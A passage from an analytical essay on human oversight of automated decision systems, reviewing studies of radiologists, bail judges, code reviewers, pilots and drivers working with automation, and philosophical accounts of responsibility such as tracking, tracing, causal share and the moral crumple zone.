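These estimates come from one city and depend on extrapolating from the defendants whom judges released to those they detained. Angelova and colleagues obtained similar results with other methods of extrapolation and other definitions of misconduct, including violent crime alone. The estimates also assume that preventing misconduct is the only legitimate aim of a bail decision. The law that these judges apply supports this assumption, since it requires them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

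The best evidence on radiologists comes from an experiment on past cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) paid 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the software's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The software alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

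Seeing the software's predictions nevertheless did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. Their estimates moved about 18 percent closer to the software's, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions made them more accurate when the software was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the software's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a faint shadow leads a radiologist and the software to suspect disease. If she treats their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence, she counts the shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that she would still be better off with the software's help if her only mistake were giving it too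 little weight. Treating the two readings as independent can leave her worse off than if she had never seen the prediction.

The experiment has limits. It measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because many of the diseases have no definitive test. The participants also knew the cases were old, and the software dated from 2019. But the experiment gives a rare estimate of the most a radiologist could add to the software's performance. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.85 alone, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's reading would have scored 0.88.

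### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Relying on a machine that is usually right is sensible, so a high rate of agreement does not prove bias. To detect bias, researchers have to look at cases where the machine was wrong, or compare the weight people give its output with the weight it deserves.

Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the machine's information too much weight relative to one's own. In a recent study, they found that radiologists on average gave it too little weight, which they call "automation neglect". Not every professional who works with a machine, then, defers to it.

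In other settings, people do follow machines closely. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges may expect less criticism for releasing a defendant who then commits a crime if an algorithm recommended the release. The study measured only how much the recommendations influenced judges, who may have been right to follow many of them.

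*Risk Assessment as Policy* describes a case that looks more like bias. In June 2017, a tool that advised American immigration officers on whom to detain stopped recommending release. The officers could still override it, but they did little to offset the change. The tool recommended detention much more often than before, and they rejected those recommendations only slightly more often. Their supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who had decided on release, which cancelled some of the officers' corrections. The officers may instead have agreed with a stricter policy, or thought that their superiors wanted one.

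### Review when machines produce more

A reviewer can also fail because she has too much to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the developers to use AI tools to double their output within a year, measured by the number of changes to the company's code. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI.

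The total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

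Approvals without comment stayed at about half of all changes, while the share of human-reviewed changes that received a comment fell from about 44 to 31 percent. The company's records do not show whether reviewers read a change carefully, or at all, before approving it without comment. But reviewers gave twice as many approvals in similar working hours, so they had less time for each.

Code quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with an unusual number of bug fixes. Human review may have been catching few serious errors, in which case reducing it did little harm. AI reviewers may have caught what humans used to catch. The damage may also not have appeared yet, since He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code would be to maintain. No one assigned changes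 to human or automated review at random, so the study shows that human review decreased but not how much that review had helped.

### What a second pilot adds

Airliners offer a test of redundancy among humans, because two pilots already supervise a highly automated aircraft. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for long periods of the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether this would be as safe as having both pilots on duty. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on earlier research, interviews with the industry, a large survey and two sets of flight simulator experiments.

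According to IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, the final report concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". The federation's members have a stake in that conclusion, but AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes a very similar one about flying with a single pilot throughout. AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that current cockpits do not sufficiently reduce risks such as fatigue, a pilot falling ill and the loss of cross-checking between pilots.

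Failing to show that flying with one pilot is as safe as flying with two is weaker evidence than finding more accidents. Manufacturers did not give Rutten and colleagues details of the systems that would support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not estimate how well those systems would work. The simulator experiment on sleep and fatigue also had few participants. The result therefore supports keeping two pilots mainly because aviation regulators expect whoever proposes a change to prove that it is safe. An agency that required proof of the second pilot's value might have made the opposite decision from the same evidence.

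A second pilot also contributes differently from a second reader of scans. One pilot's heart attack doesn't make the other's more likely, so for sudden illness the two are nearly independent, as redundancy requires. Cross-checking gives less protection, because both pilots read the same instruments and have similar training. None of this shows what the first pilot adds to the automation, since both arrangements kept at least one pilot.

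### Taking back control

The same simulator experiments are relevant to recovery, because a problem during the cruise would force the lone pilot to wake the other. Crews reported difficulty working together again after such an interruption, partly because one pilot had just woken and had not followed the flight. Sleepiness had no measurable effect on how well they flew, but earlier studies suggest that the effects of waking can last up to 35 minutes.

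European guidance already allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes in which he should not take control. The proposed rests would last two hours or more. When Rutten and colleagues' project tested a fixed recovery period, most pilots found it hard to keep to. Several called it unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes to find a problem on the aircraft he commands.

Drivers have much less time. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take control back from an automated car when there was no emergency. When they had been watching the road, they took about 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.5. The median rose to about 6 seconds when they had been reading. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 180 metres in 6 seconds and nearly 800 in 26.

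The drivers could take as long as they liked, so these times probably overstate how long people need in an emergency. But drivers need more time after taking the wheel to understand the traffic around them. A warning timed for the median driver would give half of all drivers too little time.

Two accidents involving Airbus A330s show that giving humans enough time does not ensure that they improve performance. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas flight to Perth sent false data to the flight-control computers, which twice pushed the nose down. The dives injured more than 100 people. The pilots levelled the aircraft, diverted to the nearest suitable airport and landed manually, and nobody died. Each false command was brief, so the aircraft might have survived the dives without the pilots. But they were clearly needed for the landing, because the autopilot could no longer be trusted.

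In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One pulled the nose up until the wings no longer produced enough lift, a condition called a stall. Neither co-pilot recognised the stall, nor did the captain when he returned about a minute and a half later. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

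The Air France crew had three pilots and more than the few seconds that most drivers need. All three pilots faced the same confusing instruments and alarms, so adding the captain did little to make their errors independent. The French investigators also found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. Two accidents cannot show how often pilots recover, because crews handle many similar failures without an accident. But they do show that the chance of recovery depends on both how well a crew can interpret a failure and how quickly it can act.

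### Loss of skill

Automation may itself reduce an operator's chance of recovery by leaving her with less practice. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

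*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 unaided examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 unaided examinations afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

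The study was not randomized, and several other things changed at the same time. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired or rushed. He also doubted that a doctor with over 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors might have changed their habits instead. Another commentator, Allan Tucker, noted major changes to the endoscopy department during the study.

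A change of habit could still harm patients when the software is unavailable. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the study, distinguishes automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which people practise less of what a tool does reliably and focus more on other parts of the job. An endoscopist might spend less effort searching for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. Another letter in the exchange cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors with AI assistance moved their eyes less over the bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now determine whether the effect is real.

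A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before that period and 27.2 percent after it. The seven inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent while they had the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, which did not differ significantly from their starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients.

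This makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it does not exclude a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent. The Norwegian study also lacked random assignment, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The evidence so far gives hospitals a reason to measure how well their doctors work without the software, but it is too limited for them to assume that the doctors are getting worse.

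### Would a better-designed role help?

A defender of human control can reply that these failures result from badly designed jobs. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read, or a pilot not trained for the failure he faces, would perform poorly even if a human could in principle be useful. The reply is plausible, and researchers have tested parts of it by changing people's training, work or displays.

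Training has had mixed results. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists a video, data on the software's accuracy, 50 example cases and a comprehension test, but the radiologists still combined its predictions badly with their own. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with detection software later did better on measures of quality than those who trained without it. But they compared only six people, so a few talented trainees could account for the difference. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the software switched off, and separate checks of how well doctors work with and without it. These measures would directly address the loss of skill that Budzyń and colleagues found, if it proves real.

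Dividing the work differently between people and software looks more promising. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that it would be best to give most cases either to the software alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the software's prediction. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI did different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. In their 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. These showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the person or the AI working alone, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87, which is too wide to show a benefit.

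Designers often try to improve the display by adding explanations of the machine's output. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, they increased the benefit of using AI, but only in comparison with people working alone. Explanations can therefore make a machine more helpful to people without making them a useful check on it.

Putting operators under more pressure does not seem to improve their performance. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Defendants' misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier habits.

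Defenders of human control are therefore right that humans who perform poorly in one role may still be useful in another. But an organisation cannot justify the role it gives humans now by pointing to a better one it has not tried. Much of the evidence for better roles still consists of calculations and correlations, so the hospital would have to test any new arrangement against the software alone.

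### Where humans helped

Humans helped most reliably where they were already better than the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same display, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55, 73 and 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, people may lose their value as a check as machines become better than they are at the task.

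People who were worse than the machine on average could still help if they had information it lacked. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the software did not have, reduced the radiologists' average error, but only by 4 percent. The bail judges who outperformed the algorithm seem to have had a similar advantage. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But in a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

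Extra information therefore helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. A court would struggle to choose such judges in advance, because the better judges resembled the others in age, politics and experience. The one notable difference was that fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. To find them, the court would have to compare each judge's results with the algorithm's, as Angelova and colleagues did.

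A human can also help because the machine performs very badly. In Michigan's unemployment-fraud system, the share of accusations that were wrong was less than half as high when a human had reviewed the case, though the reviewed and unreviewed cases may have differed. When most outputs are wrong, a reviewer has few correct ones to overturn by mistake, so she can meet the break-even condition without much skill.

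A human who takes over after an automated system fails only has to do better than the failed system, which is a low standard if she has time to act and understands what has happened. The Qantas pilots could tell that the aircraft was diving when it should have been level, and they could fly it by hand. The Air France pilots could also have flown their aircraft if they had recognised the stall.

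## When can a person be held responsible for what an automated system does?

A person is responsible for what an automated system does only if she had some real power over the outcome and knew, or could have known, what she was doing. The co-pilots of the Air France flight had full control of their aircraft but did not realise that it had stalled. Whether they were to blame depends on why they did not realise it. A person can also be responsible in one sense of the word but not in another.

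### Four senses of responsibility

In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) distinguishes three moral senses of responsibility with the example of Herbert, who has the final say over a company's hiring. Herbert interviews the candidates, hires Abigail and turns down April. April complains that he rejected her because of her ethnicity, and a panel concludes that he was responsible for discrimination.

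The panel might mean that Herbert is accountable, meaning he deserves blame, and perhaps a sanction, because he knew what he was doing and could have done otherwise. It might mean only that he is answerable, meaning others can ask him to explain and justify the decision. Or it might mean that the decision is attributable to him because it expresses his values and so reveals something about his character.

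Legal liability is a fourth sense of responsibility, and it can require much less. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. For example, a law can make a car's registered keeper pay for damage the car does, however careful she was. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A state that tried to convict someone when these conditions weren't met might act unfairly and lose in court.

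A person can be responsible for a mistake in some of the four senses but not others. Suppose the radiologist reads a scan carefully, accepts the software's finding that it is clear, and misses a tumour that few doctors would have seen. She is answerable, since she can explain what she looked for and why she signed. She doesn't deserve blame, and the mistake doesn't reflect badly on her values. The hospital may still have to compensate the patient.

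### Control and knowledge

Now suppose Herbert's company gives him software that recommends which applicants to reject. It recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. The software is officially accredited, so Herbert has good reason to think it fair, and he follows the recommendation. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) present this version of the case in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

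Philosophers commonly hold that a person is to blame for what happened only if she was able to influence it (the control condition) and knew, or was in a position to know, what she was doing and why it mattered (the knowledge condition). Baum and colleagues give the example of someone who switches on a light and electrocutes her neighbour through a combination of faults that nobody could have foreseen. She controlled the switch but is not to blame for the harm.

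Herbert meets the control condition because he could have ignored the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues hold that people are responsible for an action under a particular description, so Herbert may be responsible for "rejecting April's application" but not for "discriminating against April", even though he did both in a single act.

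An opaque system can keep its user from meeting the knowledge condition, because the user sees the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. With many machine-learning programs, even the developers cannot follow the steps. If the software had shown Herbert that April's postcode or university counted heavily against her, he might have recognised it as a stand-in for race. Without that information, he had little reason to object. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not responsible for the discrimination in any of the three moral senses, because he could not have known about it, he cannot give the reasons behind it, and it does not express his values.

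This conclusion goes too far for answerability. Herbert can't explain why the software ranked April last, but he can explain why he trusted it and say whether he read her application himself. The panel can judge those answers. If he had noticed that the software rejected almost every Black woman who applied, or had never asked what the accreditation covered, his ignorance would be partly his fault. He would then be indirectly responsible for the discrimination because he had failed to investigate.

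Baum and colleagues propose that the software should give the person in the loop its reasons before they decide. Even if these explanations do not improve performance, they could help Herbert meet the knowledge condition, but only if they accurately reflect how the software works and Herbert can understand them.

Responsibility may also not require explanations of single outputs. Kozlovski quotes Santoni de Sio's later view that explainable algorithms are neither sufficient nor necessary for closing gaps in responsibility. A radiologist who knows from tests that the software often misses small tumours near the ribs can take responsibility for how she relies on it, even if nobody can explain why it marked a particular scan.

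### From guidance control to tracking

Herbert's case suggests looking for responsibility in whoever makes the final decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead hold that designers, managers and commanders can have meaningful human control, even if they are far from the system when it acts.

They start from a theory of everyday responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for actions over which they have "guidance control". Guidance control has two parts. First, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a wide enough range of situations, the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may not meet this condition, because he can see that he ought to help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house.

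Second, the process must be the person's own, which it is not if someone has brainwashed her. She makes it her own by seeing that her choices affect the world and that others may react to her because of them. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result, because she chose to rely on the coin.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act. In the hospital, that process includes the radiologist, the software, the display and the rules for using them. They turn each part of guidance control into a condition that the whole process must meet.

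The first becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. "Tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies by recognising the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It classified its pictures correctly but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

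The hospital's software could fail in the same way. Suppose most of the cancer scans used to train it came from one machine, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The software might learn to look for the mark. It would do well in tests on scans from the same hospital but miss tumours in scans from elsewhere.

Software that recognises tumours reliably can still fail to track the doctors' reasons. Suppose the doctors think that missing a cancer is far worse than ordering a needless second scan, but the manufacturer set the software to treat the two errors as equally bad. If the software marked scans on weaker evidence, it would track the doctors' reasons more closely, although it would be no better at telling tumours from healthy tissue.

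The hospital could let the software read only the types of scan on which it is reliable. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under control if it had a separate lane.

A system under meaningful human control can still do wrong. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks her reasons, which is why she is guilty. Someone also has to decide whose reasons are relevant, and even the relevant reasons may not settle what the system should do, as Kozlovski argues.

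### Tracing

The second part of guidance control becomes the tracing condition. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink before driving.

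Splitting the two kinds of understanding between people is not enough. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers know that the software often misses tumours on images from older scanners, but they expect doctors to notice. The radiologist accepts that she answers for every diagnosis, but nobody has told her about the older scanners. If a patient's tumour goes unnoticed as a result, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions. (Whether such gaps are bad is a separate question.)

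The hospital could close this gap by telling the radiologist about the problem and letting her practise on images from older scanners. Alternatively, the head of radiology could study the software's limits, decide which scans it may read, and accept responsibility for that decision. This could meet the tracing condition even if no radiologist reviewed each scan.

Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot must check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a later collision that he could no longer avoid. The designers must not make such checks impossible or unreasonably hard.

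The condition is vague about how much a person has to understand. Kozlovski says this is deliberate, so that the condition can apply to many kinds of system. But the vagueness also means a hospital could claim to meet the condition after giving the head of radiology an hour's briefing.

Baum and colleagues question whether people so far from a decision can bear responsibility for it at all. So many people may have contributed to a system that none of them is clearly responsible for what it does (the "problem of many hands"). Even a well-tested system can produce a harmful output that nobody could have foreseen. A developer who has built the least biased hiring software possible has arguably done nothing wrong, even if it discriminates against an applicant in a rare case. Baum and colleagues therefore often want a person in the loop who sees each recommendation and can reject it. They make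 exceptions where the stakes are low and for some systems, such as driverless cars, that leave no time to hand control to a person.

The disagreement is partly about what the person is responsible for. The head of radiology can be responsible for using software with a known error rate without being to blame for one particular missed tumour. April may also want someone to blame for what happened to her. But if Herbert could not have detected the bias, she cannot blame him either, so adding him to the process helps only if he can also know what he is doing.

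### Measuring the human's causal share

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* presents a measure of how much a human contributes to what a system does. It uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty, measured in bits. The result of tossing a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and the result of tossing a two-headed coin has none.

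Let *Z* be the action that the human and the automation finally produce, and let *A* be everything the automation contributes, including its measurements, analysis and recommendation. Then:

human's causal share = *H*(*Z* given *A*) ÷ *H*(*Z*)

*H*(*Z*) is the total uncertainty about the action, and *H*(*Z* given *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the automation's part. Under the model's assumptions, all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

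Suppose the radiologist decides which patients with a suspicious lump should have a biopsy, and half of them do. The total uncertainty is then one bit. If the software contributes only a recommendation, and this predicts her decision 90 percent of the time whichever way it goes, the remaining uncertainty is:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47

Her causal share is therefore about 0.47. It falls quickly as her decisions become more predictable:

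| How often the recommendation predicts her decision | Her causal share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon whose operator makes the best possible use of the automation's advice. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, her share fell below 20 percent. When both were very good at this, and equally so, her share was between 40 and 60 percent. When time pressure was ignored, her share was the same whether she had to approve each attack or could only stop it, because she had the same information and the same final say. These results assume a perfectly rational operator and a system that does not change over time.

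A causal share doesn't measure blame, and because it is an average over many cases, it can't settle who was at fault in one of them. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure that does apply to single events. It gives a person a score of 1 ÷ (*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's choices, that would have made her own choice decisive. If three doctors vote unanimously to send a patient home, one vote has to change before any other doctor's vote becomes decisive, so each doctor scores one half. If the vote is two to one, each doctor in the majority scores 1. But even a doctor who scores 1 may be blameless, for example if a colleague had given her the wrong patient's scan.

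A causal share also does not measure how carefully someone worked. A radiologist who studies every scan and agrees with excellent software 99 percent of the time has a share of 0.08, the same as one who reverses a random 1 percent of its recommendations and signs the rest without looking. A radiologist who ignored the software and tossed a coin would have a share of 1, but her patients would be unlikely to say she was in control.

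The automation's share also includes human choices, such as the engineers' decision about how much evidence the software needs. The measure is more useful as a warning. If the radiologist's share is close to zero, the hospital shouldn't tell patients that she is responsible for their diagnoses until it has found out whether she could change a wrong result.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could barely influence. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

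The best-known example involving a driverless car is the death of Elaine Herzberg. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver employed by Uber sat at the wheel to take over if needed.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts the last seconds before the crash, based on the US National Transportation Safety Board's report. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its designers had not prepared it for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crosswalk, and for the next 4.1 seconds it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for her to prevent it. The driver had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, allegedly at her phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds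 before the car hit Herzberg.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of probation. Uber faced no criminal charges and settled with members of Herzberg's family.

The driver deserves some blame and was not simply a scapegoat, because she met both the control condition and the knowledge condition for looking away. The warning gave her no chance to act, but she could have watched the road and braked without one. Attentive drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator typically took over in about 4.5 seconds, so an attentive driver in her seat might have prevented the collision or at least made it less severe. She also knew that watching the road was her job. Baum and colleagues call her the most obvious candidate for responsibility, though not the only one.

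But Uber had also given her a task that people do badly. She was supposed to keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot just above the brake, and the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without her having to intervene. The Safety Board also found that the company had a poor safety culture. According to Kozlovski, naming the safety driver as the responsible person would not by itself meet the tracing condition, which requires that she have suitable training and a system that lets her act on her responsibility. The managers who set up the tests had more power over her training and the system than she did, so she could deserve some of the blame and also have taken some that belonged to them.

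### Power on paper and power in practice

Chiodo and colleagues use an idea from the theory of computation to distinguish a person who influences an automated system from one who is only present. The idea is a program that can question an outside source, called an "oracle". They treat the person as the oracle and ask whether different answers from her would change the system's output.

In what they call trivial monitoring, the human can only let the machine finish or stop it. In endpoint action, the machine does its work and the human then makes one choice that determines the result. In involved interaction, the two pass work back and forth with no fixed limit, and the human's answers affect what the machine does next. For example, a radiologist is doing trivial monitoring if she can only release or withhold the software's report, and endpoint action if she chooses among three diagnoses it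 offers. If she can tell it to compare an earlier scan, disregard a blurred area and try again, that is involved interaction.

An organisation can believe it has the second arrangement when it has the first. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score counted as a solely automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The lender had a person at the end of the process, but according to Chiodo and colleagues, that person considered only the score.

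The label "trivial monitoring" can understate a person's control. Chiodo and colleagues apply it to the Uber car that killed Herzberg, but stopping the car in time would have saved her life. A person has real power to stop a system if they have time to act and can tell when they should.

Chiodo and colleagues warn courts against treating the person in the loop as a default scapegoat, since many failures come from other people's decisions. They give the example of the April 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. The alarm system displayed a fire warning without an exact location. The employee who received it was working alone on his third day in the job. He telephoned a guard, who climbed to the wrong attic, and nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the first alarm. Other people had decided how to train the employee and what the alarm would display, and had required someone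 to check the attic before calling for help.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might learn from British asbestos cases when nobody can establish whose contribution caused the harm. In 2006, the House of Lords held that several employers could each be liable for a worker's cancer in proportion to how much they had exposed the worker to asbestos, even though nobody could tell whose asbestos had caused it. A similar rule could make Uber and its suppliers pay for a crash, but it would not show which of them deserved blame.

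Chiodo and colleagues also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off, in which more interaction between a human and a machine lets the human steer the result better but makes it harder to explain who caused a failure. This worry is reasonable in practice, because fifty exchanges are harder to untangle than one. But they assume that a process nobody can predict is also one nobody can explain afterwards. Nobody can predict a whole game of chess, yet a record of the moves can show where the loser went wrong. A hospital that recorded the software's output and the radiologist's responses could often trace a failure in the same way.

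Operators' impressions may be a poor guide to how much control they have. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator with a car that partly steered itself. In some drives, the automation applied force to the steering wheel throughout, along with the driver, while in others it gave way when the driver steered firmly enough. During every automated drive, the car headed towards a motorcyclist without warning, and only the driver could prevent a crash. Afterwards, the drivers rated how much control and responsibility they had felt.

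Slower reactions were associated with a stronger sense of control, although George and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that a late reaction may require a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. The researchers found no link between how responsible drivers felt and how often those drivers took over or how far they departed from the automation's path. Some drivers said they felt less responsible when the car could have finished the manoeuvre without them, or when the steering wheel pushed them into a move.

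George and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The drivers were all between 23 and 36, came from one university community, and could steer but not brake. Still, the findings give companies a reason not to rely on operators' reports that they feel in control. They could instead introduce faults during tests and measure how often operators prevent harm.

### How much power is enough

A person can have real power over results without improving them on average. The radiologist whose false overrides outnumber the errors she corrects can still change any result, has time to study each scan and knows the software's weaknesses, even if the hospital would get better results without her. The patient can fairly blame her if she carelessly overrides a correct result, and can ask her for an explanation if she signs a report that misses a tumour.

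Another radiologist has only five seconds for each scan, or works for a hospital that routinely reverses her overrides. She may have to compensate patients if the law or her contract makes her liable, and she may deserve criticism for agreeing to sign reports she could not check. But she is not to blame for a missed tumour if she had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

To be responsible for what an automated system does, a person must have the power to change it, which is a weaker requirement than improving the system's performance. A radiologist who makes a system's diagnoses more accurate by reviewing them must be able to change at least some of them, but she can have that power and still make them less accurate.

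## Why does it matter that a person is responsible?

People usually give one of three reasons for wanting a person to be responsible. The first is that people take more care when they will suffer for their mistakes. The second is that someone harmed by a system deserves to have a person answer for the harm. The third is that some decisions call for moral judgement, which people want from another person.

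An answer is really about performance if it gives no reason to keep the radiologist when the hospital would get the same results without her.

### Penalties as a reason to take care

Suppose the radiologist checks scans that the software has marked as clear, and the software has missed a tumour in 1 percent of them. She catches 20 percent of these tumours if she skims and 60 percent if she reviews each scan carefully, which takes her 1 unit of effort per scan. When she also misses a tumour, there is a 50 percent chance that someone traces the miss to her.

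Careful review lowers her chance of a traced miss by 0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.002 per scan. If she thinks only of her own costs, the effort is worthwhile when the penalty for a traced miss is more than 1 ÷ 0.002, or 500. In general:

penalty needed = *e* ÷ (*p* × *d* × *t*)

Here *e* is the effort of careful review, *p* is the machine's error rate, *d* is the increase in the share of errors she catches, and *t* is the chance that someone traces a miss to her.

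If better software makes errors in only 0.1 percent of cases, the penalty must exceed 5,000 to keep her reviewing carefully. A hospital that installed this software and left the penalty at 1,000 would give her a reason to start skimming. Its patients would still be safer than before, because skimming would leave errors in 0.08 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when she reviewed the worse software carefully.

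Most radiologists care about their patients as well as themselves, so a smaller penalty might be enough. But even a conscientious person has limited time, and the benefit of checking another scan falls as errors become rarer.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a similar problem for someone who can either accept a machine's answer or work out her own. If she is rational and trusts the machine, she accepts its answer when:

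machine's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − *e* ÷ (reward + penalty)

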